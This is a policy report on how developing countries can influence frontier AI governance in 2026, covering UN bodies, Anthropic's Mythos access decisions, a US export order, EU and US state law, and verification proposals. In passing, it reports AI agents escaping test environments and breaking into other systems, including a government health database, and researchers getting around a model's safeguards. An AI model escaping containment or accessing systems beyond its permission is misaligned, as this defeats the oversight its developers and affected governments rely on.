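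The organisers acknowledged that attendance alone was not enough. López said that effective participation took "much more than just being here in a room", including skills, infrastructure, money and institutions. Gill, the head of the UN's digital office, said that without capacity "Dialogues are monologues and science is just abstract".

States had nearly equal rights to attend the Dialogue, less equal chances to be heard, and very unequal power to act on what they heard. If the American representative disagreed with a proposal, her government could ignore it and keep its companies under its own law, while Malawi's minister could only use his three minutes of speaking time to object to American policy.

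Supporters emphasize the value of a universal forum. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, described the legitimacy of its universal membership as the UN's "one unparalleled comparative advantage". In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, describe the meeting as a rare opportunity while other channels for international cooperation are shrinking. Their point is stronger because the United States attended despite its hostility to global governance. It might have stayed away if the meeting had been going to negotiate binding commitments.

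After the Dialogue, participants in an event that the Global Network Initiative helped to organise concluded that international AI governance had created platforms for exchange but had not shown how contributions shape outcomes. They also found that affected communities still had more symbolic inclusion than real agency. The Dialogue is open to this criticism because it received about 1,500 submissions and produced four paragraphs on points of convergence, so a farmers' group in Tanzania has little chance of tracing what its submission changed.

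The lack of a negotiated outcome is a weaker criticism of this meeting, since the General Assembly had not asked for one. Negotiations might also have taken up both days and produced something as mild as the New Delhi declaration. The general language is a more serious problem. The Assembly had already endorsed capacity-building, human rights and wider participation in its 2024 AI resolutions, so the areas of convergence mostly confirm old agreements. Tallinn also objected to the pace, saying that AI was developing from quarter to quarter and that governance that works "on a yearly basis" would fall behind.

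## Where decisions about frontier AI were taken in 2026

Companies and a few governments made decisions about particular AI models throughout 2026, but governments made none in Geneva. Anthropic chose who could use a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than almost any human. The US government then made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models worldwide for more than two weeks. The European Union gained the power to keep models off its market, the United States and China discussed AI at two summits, and China founded its own international organisation. Only the Chinese organisation gave other developing countries a formal role.

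### Who received Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The model had found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a staff note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that it scored 84% on a test of writing attacks on the Firefox browser, compared with 15% for the previous best model (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026).

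Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, all with headquarters in the United States: the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, the non-profit Linux Foundation, and the large technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon (through its cloud division). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, the same sum that the first draft of the Compact had set as the target for a global AI fund.

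The announcement mentions discussions with only the US government and argues that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations later in April, the White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Its reported concerns were security and a shortage of computing power. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), a company spokesperson replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that talks with the government about adding organisations were continuing.

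The expansion that followed on 2 June was twice as large. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries after several weeks of work with existing partners, software maintainers and the US government. So Anthropic made the decision, but it had to take the US government's views into account.

Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times identified 14 of the countries, which Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) lists as Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only G77 member among the 14, and none of them is on the Advisory Body's list of 118. At least two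 countries remain unnamed and could be developing countries.

Business Today reports that India's government and technology firms had been in talks with US officials about testing the model on critical systems. The expected users included Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and CERT-In, the national agency that responds to cyberattacks. India did not get access through the UN.

Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Malawi has fewer than 25 million people, so no Malawian bank or hospital could meet that figure by serving only its own population. The criterion still makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with a scarce tool, since repairs to widely used software also protect people in Malawi.

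### Banks and clinics outside the programme

Much of the software in developing countries does not come from companies like Microsoft. FinDev Gateway (2026), a website about financial services for poor people, doubted that Glasswing's protections would reach the small lenders, community banks and mobile-money operators that serve them. Adrian and colleagues write that developing economies use the same shared infrastructure as rich ones, but have fewer resources to defend it and less access to frontier tools. These economies also rely more on small suppliers that write custom financial software and are slow to repair it.

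A mobile-money company in Dar es Salaam, for example, might run on Linux servers that are safer because of Glasswing, while its payment software, written by a local firm, has never been checked by an advanced model. According to the IMF note, AI is less effective against custom-built systems than against widely used ones, which gives such software some protection. But this advantage may not last. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The selected organisations therefore got a head start on repairs over companies like the one in Dar es Salaam.

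A few developing countries had another way to learn about the model. Anthropic was due to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, according to TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had asked for the briefing. South Africa sits on the board, so its central bank could hear from the developer directly, but most African central banks have no seat.

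Access has since become less exclusive. On 6 October Anthropic opened a programme through which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access. A team in Tanzania could now apply for a model it had no obvious way to obtain in April, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

### The American order of 12 June

Anthropic released two newer models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, and the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

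The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. in Washington, after midnight in Nairobi. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. A Kenyan hospital that had started using Fable 5 that week would have lost access over the weekend, and neither the hospital nor the Kenyan government would have had anywhere to appeal.

The order came after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic considered the recall unjustified but complied. It then trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often.

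Rich countries were shut out too. The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* reported that euro-area finance ministers had already demanded access to Mythos after discovering that no EU institution could see what it was finding. At the start of June, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body to get access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The US order cut ENISA off less than two weeks later. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the preview version.

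On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. At that point Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. In its announcement, the company also promised designated American agencies early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to test them. The announcement included no such promise to other governments, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release.

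A single letter from the US government changed what a developer offered to hundreds of millions of people. No UN body has comparable power. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as the government feared, the order would have protected Malawians as well as Americans. But the government acted for American security, and it could equally have left a model on sale that was harmful mainly in Malawi.

While the order was in force, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing launched models that they presented as alternatives (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). Having more suppliers gives states that bear the risks of AI more choice, but it also increases the number of companies whose safety decisions they can't control.

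### European and American state law

The EU can constrain AI developers based elsewhere. Its AI Act covers any company that places a model on the European market, including OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

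By mid-October the Commission had reportedly used this law to ask Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month. The Act's research exemption may be an obstacle, since some lawyers argue that it covers this kind of testing.

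Developing countries had no vote on the EU AI Act and have none on its enforcement, but they may still benefit from it. If the European Commission makes a developer fix a dangerous fault, the developer will often find it simplest to fix it everywhere. But the Act defines the most serious category of risk partly by its effect on the EU market. A model that gives dangerous medical advice only in Tigrinya might never attract the Commission's attention, and the Eritrean government could not make the Commission investigate.

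California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The frameworks are useful to governments everywhere because officials in any country can read them. They are also among the few documents about frontier safety that developers must publish by law.

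The rest of SB 53 does less for foreigners. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The victims need not be Californian, so an attack on hospitals in Lagos could qualify. But incident reports go to California's emergency services office and are exempt from the state's public records law, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties. Nigeria would therefore depend on California to act. From 2027, it can read an anonymised annual summary of the incidents.

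Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law will also require independent annual audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Who does the audits and what they cover will matter to people far from Illinois, whose governments will have no part in deciding either.

The European and Californian legislators could not have cited the Panel's findings because they wrote their laws before the Panel existed. The AI Act does refer to older UN texts, such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child. SB 53 could give future UN texts some influence, since it requires each large developer to describe how it incorporates international standards into its safety framework. If developing countries helped write a standard for testing models in many languages, a large Californian developer would have to explain publicly how it had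 applied the standard, though it could say that it had done very little.

### The US–China summits

The United States and China can each restrain their own developers, so an agreement between them could affect almost every frontier model. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

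US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Other governments therefore can't tell exactly what the two countries promised or whether either is complying.

China supports the G77's statements at the UN, but it negotiated for itself in these talks. No other developing country took part, and the published accounts of the results do not mention the Panel or the Dialogue. Neither body could have dealt with Bessent's subject, because Resolution 79/325 limits both to civilian AI.

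Warnings shared through the incident channel could be very valuable to countries outside it. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese payment network that also handles transactions in Laos. The US government could warn the Chinese government within hours, while the Laotian central bank might learn of it from the news. The two governments could pass such warnings on to other countries, but they have announced no arrangement for doing so. A small channel has some advantages, since companies and security agencies are more likely to admit a failure to one counterpart than to all 193 UN member states.

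### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and global governance on AI. Its stated aim is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Guterres attended the signing, and the agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter.

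The ministry names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders, alongside China. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela. Ten founders are African and 12 are Asian, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the eight as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

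At least 17 of the 37 states are among the 118 that the Advisory Body counted as having joined none of the seven initiatives. Seven of the 17 signed in late July, and six are named founders. The other four are inferred from the totals, since WAICO has ten African founders and only six African states had joined any of the seven initiatives. China has therefore included many governments that the Western-led groups left out, and included them at the founding, when members have the best chance of shaping how an organisation works.

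How much influence those members will have is unclear. The official Chinese accounts of the signing do not cover how members will vote, who will pay, or whether China will have special rights as host. If each member has one vote and a majority decides, Laos and Togo could help pass a work programme that China opposes. If decisions require consensus, any member, including China, could block them. If votes or staff depend on contributions, the smaller members might attend but have little influence.

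The official accounts of WAICO also describe no duties for AI developers. Members could use WAICO to demand safety tests from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, but its announced mandate does not oblige the companies to comply. It has even less influence over American companies, since the United States is not among the signatories named so far. A government that mainly wants training, equipment and cheaper models might gain more from WAICO than from the UN, but it would be taking help from China, which has its own technology to sell.

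### The four tests applied

The table considers developing countries without a frontier developer, so it leaves out China.

| Channel | Presence | Information | Agenda | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Mythos Preview | No part in the decision | Access for selected Indian organisations, published summaries for others | None | None |
| EU and US state law | None | Published safety frameworks, but not incident reports | None | None of their own, though they may benefit from fixes |
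| US–China talks | None | Public remarks only | None | None |
| WAICO | Yes, for signatories | Not yet clear | Possible, but voting rules not announced | No duties on developers announced |
| The Panel | Citizens serve as individuals, governments question the Co-Chairs | Independent review of published evidence | Can suggest subjects | None |
| The Dialogue | Yes, open to all UN members | Speeches, submissions and discussions | Yes, mainly on capacity | None |

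The bodies that admit developing countries have the least power over developers, partly because governments with power over AI companies have little reason to share it, and partly because the bodies are new. WAICO, the Panel and the Dialogue all were established or began work in 2026, whereas American export controls and European market regulation draw on decades of practice.

At the UN, Malawi's minister spoke in Geneva and can question the Panel's Co-Chairs in New York, but has no regular occasion to question Anthropic or the White House. Of the channels in the table, only the Panel offers a country like Malawi an assessment of frontier AI by experts who are barred from taking instructions from a developer or a government.

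### Leverage outside the UN

States without frontier developers still have some power. The EU has no developer at the frontier, yet American companies must answer its questions because they want to sell to its roughly 450 million relatively rich people. India also has a large market, and its technology companies supply AI products to clients around the world. In June, according to Anthropic, Tata Consultancy Services agreed to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. India's size and industry probably helped it get access to Mythos Preview, though no source shows that they were decisive. Access to a model also gives a state much less influence than a say over its release would.

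Smaller states could gain some of the EU's leverage over AI developers by copying its rules. A developer that has already prepared safety documents for EU regulators can give the same documents to Kenya with little extra work, so it has less reason to abandon the Kenyan market. Chatham House suggests that coalitions of governments, researchers and AI laboratories agree on common standards for other countries to adopt, and cites the AI Act as a model. But rules written for Europe may miss African problems, and a ministry with two AI specialists can't check a thousand pages of documentation.

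Joint procurement might suit such a ministry better. Several Caribbean governments, for example, could together refuse to buy any chatbot for their health services until an independent laboratory had tested it. They would still be a small customer in a market that American suppliers dominate. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites a RAND analysis which found that American language models received about 93% of visits to the main platforms in August 2025, and Chinese ones about 6%. The figures exclude people who download a model and run it themselves, which is the most realistic alternative for a government that wants to leave an American supplier.

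Developing countries also supply things that AI companies need. A joint statement by two civil society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, lists minerals, land, energy, water and the labour of people who help train models. The networks describe this as exploitation and say that communities supply these resources "without the voice and power" to shape the result. A supplier gains leverage only if its customers can't easily go elsewhere. Zambian copper, for instance, passes through traders, refineries and cable makers before it reaches a data centre, so an export ban would cost Zambia tax revenue long before it delayed the development of a model in California.

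Data centres offer a more direct connection, because the host government controls the land, the permits and often the electricity. In return for access to these, it could ask for reserved computing time or early warning of dangerous test results. The United Arab Emirates, a G77 member, has shown that a developing country can change American policy on AI hardware. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the United States relaxed its restrictions on selling AI chips to the UAE after the country's support in a conflict with Iran. But the UAE has money, energy and strategic value that Tanzania can't match. It also obtained more chips for itself, with no sign of any new limit on what developers do with theirs.

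Countries can also pool their resources. Chatham House mentions a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African "AI factory" initiative that develops models in African languages and charges in local currencies. These schemes make it easier to do without a foreign supplier, but they would give governments very little say over a future model like Mythos.

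None of these accounts describes a developing country using its market, minerals or land to make a frontier developer delay a release or change a safeguard. Some of this bargaining happens in private, so a success may have gone unreported. The documented gains of 2026 were in access. Indian organisations got a model and the UAE got chips, both through dealings with the United States.

### Looking for a decision that followed a UN text

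If a company or government changed its conduct because of a UN text, that would be better evidence of the new bodies' influence than any amount of speaking time. Anthropic's announcements of 7 April, 2 June, 12 June and 30 June do not mention the Panel, the Dialogue or the Compact, and neither do the Chinese foreign ministry's account of WAICO's founding or the published reports of what Trump and Xi agreed. The only UN text mentioned in any of these sources is the 1945 UN Charter, to which WAICO refers.

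The timing partly excuses this silence. The Panel first met in March, and its preliminary report reached governments on 1 July, the day after the United States lifted its export controls. Nobody could have consulted the Panel about Mythos Preview. The notice of 6 October about wider access is a fairer test because it came after both the report and the brief on loss of control. Anthropic's notice does not mention the Panel either, but it is only a few sentences long.

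The European Commission comes closest to being an example of the Panel's influence. The Panel published its brief on OpenAI's escaped agents on 21 September, and by mid-October the Commission was reportedly asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the same kind of failure. European officials may well have read the brief, but they would probably have asked the same questions without it, because they also had the companies' own disclosures and a new law to enforce.

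## The 2027 decisions and the proposals for giving states more say

Governments can change what the UN's two AI bodies do in 2027, when they have to try to agree on priorities for AI governance and may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. No UN text is known to have changed a decision about frontier AI in 2026. Officials, scientists and campaigners have proposed ways to give states without frontier developers more information about the technology, or some control over it. Most of these proposals need the cooperation of the United States and China.

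### The calendar

The president of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha as Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations. Williams is the UN ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people and one of the Advisory Body's 118. Cha is the ambassador of South Korea, which has its own AI industry. In February 2026, Cha and Kenya's ambassador hosted a meeting on AI diplomacy. Participants widely agreed that the UN's universality and legitimacy gave it a "unique responsibility" to provide an inclusive forum, according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026).

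The Dialogue will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. The Panel will present its first full report at the Dialogue. Joris de Mooij writes in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) that the review of the Compact follows in September.

Williams and Cha have 199 days between their appointment and the Dialogue, seven weeks fewer than their predecessors had. Their job is also harder because they must seek an agreement among governments, in addition to running and summarising the meeting as the first Co-Chairs did. The first Co-Chairs noted that governments still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

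### What paragraphs 8 and 12 require

Under paragraph 8 of the UN General Assembly resolution, the Co-Chairs are to consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These would feed into the September review, so the talks can continue after the May meeting. The understandings would not be binding, but governments could cite them. For example, if incident reporting were listed as a priority, Kenya could point to that when asking the United States to share warnings about American models.

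The Co-Chairs have to take the Geneva summary into account, and the UN Innovation Network's list of areas of convergence leaves out frontier AI. A government that wants frontier safety among the priorities will therefore have to argue for it. Interest in AI is growing. In September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers in the Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But many of them may have been thinking of jobs, schools or data centres rather than frontier safety.

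Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" decide during the review whether the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue continue, but it does not have to. The resolution sets no end date for either body and provides for a Dialogue every year, so the natural reading is that both continue unless the Assembly acts. An opponent could argue that their mandates lapse without a renewal. Supporters might also want an explicit renewal, since donors may hesitate to fund a body whose future is in doubt.

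### What one state could block, and what a majority could do

The resolution sets no voting rule for either decision. Governments could seek consensus, which a single formal objection would block, or put a resolution to a vote in the Assembly.

| Aim | If governments insist on consensus | If the Assembly votes without US support |
|---|---|---|
| Common understandings | One state can block the text or force out a sentence | A majority can adopt the same priorities as a recommendation |
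| Renewing the two bodies | One state can block an agreed renewal | A majority can renew them |
| Letting the Panel commission studies | One state can block the change | A majority can change the mandate, but budget decisions need two-thirds |
| Getting unpublished test results from American developers | One state can block even a request | A majority can ask, but the developers can refuse |

Consensus formally gives Malawi the same power as the United States, but in practice it favours whichever state is least concerned about failing to reach agreement. Malawi wants a text and would lose by blocking one, while the United States said in 2025 that governments did not need to agree on common understandings. Williams and Cha could put a disputed sentence in their own summary, which needs nobody's approval, but it would carry less weight there than in an agreed text.

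The G77 has enough members to win a vote if they turn up and vote the same way. A majority could preserve the two bodies and also expand what they do, for instance by letting the Panel commission research on AI harms in countries where little has been done. But the United States is the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget and could withhold money.

Outvoting the United States might also drive it away. The one precedent is mildly encouraging, since the United States lost the February 2026 vote on the Panel's 40 members and still sent a representative to Geneva in July. But a vote on making demands of American companies could provoke a stronger reaction than a vote on appointments.

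The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. On 23 September 2026, it held a meeting that the Center on International Cooperation describes as the Council's first specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned at the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A binding resolution is therefore very unlikely for now.

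### Common baselines for frontier systems

Guterres told the Geneva Dialogue that the world needed "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He argued that when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology", according to the United Nations transcript. For example, a baseline could require developers to check before release that a model refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Swahili as in English. Tanzania could copy that requirement into its own law, and developers would find it harder to dismiss as one small market's demand.

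The idea has some support from industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Security Council for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for fast ways to report and classify incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. At the same meeting, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN, according to Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

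Kratsios replied that the technology's rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls, and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Under Russia's terms, any state could veto a baseline, and a state that accepted one would still decide alone how to apply it.

Altman's support makes developers more likely to follow a common standard, but a standard that OpenAI helps to write may require little that OpenAI doesn't already do. Guterres did not say what the baselines would contain or who would write them. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the idea.

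### Shared evaluation of models

Camelli and de Mooij (2026) give the most detailed plan for the Dialogue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a paper that Norway funded and New York University's Center on International Cooperation published. They want governments to negotiate a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes. One would set common testing methods, risk categories and minimum transparency requirements for frontier models, and thresholds above which developers must disclose information. Another would cover access to computing power, multilingual data and a voluntary fund.

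This package could appeal to more governments than a text on safety alone, because developing countries would get something they have asked for since 2024. Common tests would also help them directly. A regulator in Ghana can't easily compare safety reports from two developers that each designed their own test. If both had to use the same test, the regulator could see which model did better, even without staff who could run it.

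Camelli and de Mooij acknowledge that the plan depends on developers' cooperation. They also expect resistance from governments invested in the G7's process and the AI summits, and warn that small states may end up negotiating with companies as well as other governments.

Their plan also relies on the Panel to validate safety data and define evaluation protocols. Resolution 79/325 confines the Panel to analysing existing research without prescribing policy, so the Assembly would have to widen the Panel's mandate or give the work to someone else. The process would take 24 months, so even if it had started when the paper appeared in January 2026, it would have ended four months after the review. Governments were supposed to settle the outline in Geneva, but they negotiated nothing there. The evaluation annex could still become one of the common understandings without the other five.

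### Checking what developers do

A shared test is of little use if nobody can tell whether a developer ran it honestly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* examines how outsiders could check developers' claims without learning their secrets. The board's independent scientists focus on computing power, which frontier developers need, outsiders can measure, and a few companies control.

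One scheme would require a developer to notify its own government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computers would check for that notice before granting access to large-scale capacity. The board considers the scheme technically feasible. Its value to a risk-bearing state depends mainly on who receives the notice. Malawi would learn nothing if developers notified only the US or Chinese government. If they notified an international body that shared the information with its members, Malawi would at least know that a powerful model was coming, though not what it could do.

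Another method, which could reveal more, uses "confidential computing", a feature of some recent chips that lets a developer and an outside tester run a program they have both inspected. The developer supplies the model, the tester supplies the questions, and each sees only the final result. Tanzania's health ministry could use this to put a thousand Swahili medical questions to an unreleased model. The model would stay secret, and the questions could not leak into its training data. The developer would still have to agree to the test, and the board warns that some governments' hackers might be able to break the protection.

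Distrustful rivals might need stronger safeguards, such as neutral data centres that they build and guard together, or chips that report how their owners use them. The most optimistic experts estimate that such chips could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it can't be done. Developers might also evade hardware checks by smuggling chips or renting computers in another country. No current technique lets outsiders reliably verify a frontier model's inner workings.

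Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council that states needed evaluation and verification systems to assess frontier AI capabilities, Xinhua reported. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects significant resistance to such checks, because governments may regard them as intrusive and developers may fear for their own security. A country like Malawi could ask for access to the results, but it could not build the system without the cooperation of the states that host the developers.

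### Testing laboratories in the regions

Regional testing depends much less on the United States and China. In Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), 18 organisations active in Latin America and the Caribbean, including Chile's national AI centre, call for the region to run its own AI testing, evaluation and certification. Laboratories would use data that reflect local languages, and countries would accept one another's audits. If a Chilean laboratory found that a chatbot gave dangerous advice about diabetes in Spanish, Honduras would not need to repeat the tests before refusing to buy it.

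In Geneva, Costa Rica's minister made a similar proposal for mutual recognition, so the idea has some government support. It also fits the organisations' aim of concentrating on harms people already suffer, such as identity fraud, without neglecting the emerging risks of frontier models.

The main obstacles are shortages of money and specialised staff. The region receives only 1.12% of global AI investment, and it trains people more widely in basic AI skills than in the specialised ones a testing laboratory needs. Globethics proposes funding the region's AI needs through public money, development banks and contributions from frontier developers. If developers' money went to the laboratories, the testers would depend on the companies whose products they assess.

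A laboratory in Santiago could examine models on the market, but it would need the developer's permission to test one before release. It also could not protect a port in Barbados from an attacker using a model that nobody in the region had bought. The organisations want to work with the international network of AI safety institutes, which might help. Regional laboratories could contribute knowledge of local languages in return, since few testers in Washington or London know how people in rural Guatemala phrase a medical question in K'iche'.

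### An international AI agency

In its 2024 report for the United Nations, the Advisory Body considered an agency with powers to monitor AI, verify compliance and enforce rules, but decided not to recommend one. It wrote that the case for one "has not been made thus far" and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. But it also listed developments that might justify one, including the prospect of "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems".

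OpenAI's escaped agents came close to that description. Two days after the Panel published its brief on them, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Advisory Body left it to governments to decide on an agency, but warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late.

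An agency could investigate such incidents, coordinate emergency responses and help victims obtain a remedy. This would matter more to Laos than to Australia, which has its own security specialists and close ties with the United States.

The best-known model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they don't divert it to weapons. According to the Advisory Body, 182 states have signed its comprehensive safeguards agreements. Developing countries might like a similar arrangement for AI, because it would combine technical help with safety. But full nuclear inspections apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the states that already have the most dangerous technology. A country such as Malawi has little to offer the United States in return for letting inspectors into its AI laboratories.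 The Advisory Body adds that AI is harder to define than nuclear material and easier to hide.

Civil aviation may be a better model for importing countries. According to the United Nations report, the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards work through market access, so a plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit. Countries could similarly refuse AI models that lack a recognised certificate. Every importing country controls access to its own market, but a small one would need many partners before a developer cared about being excluded.

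In Geneva, a few governments called for binding international rules, and the Latin American organisations want a binding agreement with a monitoring body and regular reports from states. The Assembly could start treaty negotiations by majority vote, but it could not make the United States join. Without US membership, the monitoring body would have no right to inspect most of the major AI developers.

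### Should a few states agree first?

All these proposals raise the question of whether the few states able to constrain frontier developers should make rules first and admit others later. The main argument for starting with a few states comes from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which says that because so few companies control the necessary computing power, a verification system would need agreement from "a smaller number of players". The United States and China could restrain nearly every frontier developer without the other 191 UN members, which together could restrain very few.

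Including every country from the start also has a drawback, which even supporters of the UN process recognise. De Mooij writes in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the inclusivity behind the Dialogue's legitimacy makes substantive agreement harder. He doubts that it will be easy to get all countries to agree on more than the minimum acceptable to everyone. If countries argued for two years over the definition of frontier AI, several generations of models would be superseded in that time.

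Small groups of countries have written rules that others later adopted. The Advisory Body cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. The task force has no treaty, but its recommendations gained wide acceptance because ignoring them damaged a country's reputation. Similarly, the United States and China could agree to test models for hacking ability before release, and other countries could join once the method worked. The evidence from the Advisory Body and the Scientific Advisory Board is a good argument for such an agreement, though neither body concludes that the UN should wait for one.

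The Advisory Body, by contrast, argued that leaving AI governance to a few developers and their host countries would impose the consequences on most people "without their having any say". Camelli and de Mooij also argue that rules made by clubs would reflect the power of a narrow group. The danger is practical as well as moral. An American–Chinese safety test would probably cover biological weapons and attacks on American and Chinese networks, but neither government has much reason to check whether a model gives safe medical advice in Tigrinya.

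The Advisory Body also warned that only worldwide rules could prevent a "race to the bottom" on safety. One reason to agree is that if two governments limited the training of dangerous models, a developer might rent computers in a third country and do the training there.

A defender of small groups could fairly reply that, for limits on training, this justifies admitting only the countries with large data centres, which are far fewer than the UN's 193 members. The reply doesn't apply to the misuse of downloadable models, which can happen anywhere.

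The objection about legitimacy depends largely on whom the rules restrain. If the United States and China agreed to delay their own most dangerous models, Malawi would be safer without giving anything up. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board also describes a licensing system that could reserve large-scale computing power for certified developers from participating countries. Rules like that need the agreement of the countries they shut out. A university in Nairobi, for example, might lose access to rented computers because Kenya had not joined a scheme it had no part in writing.

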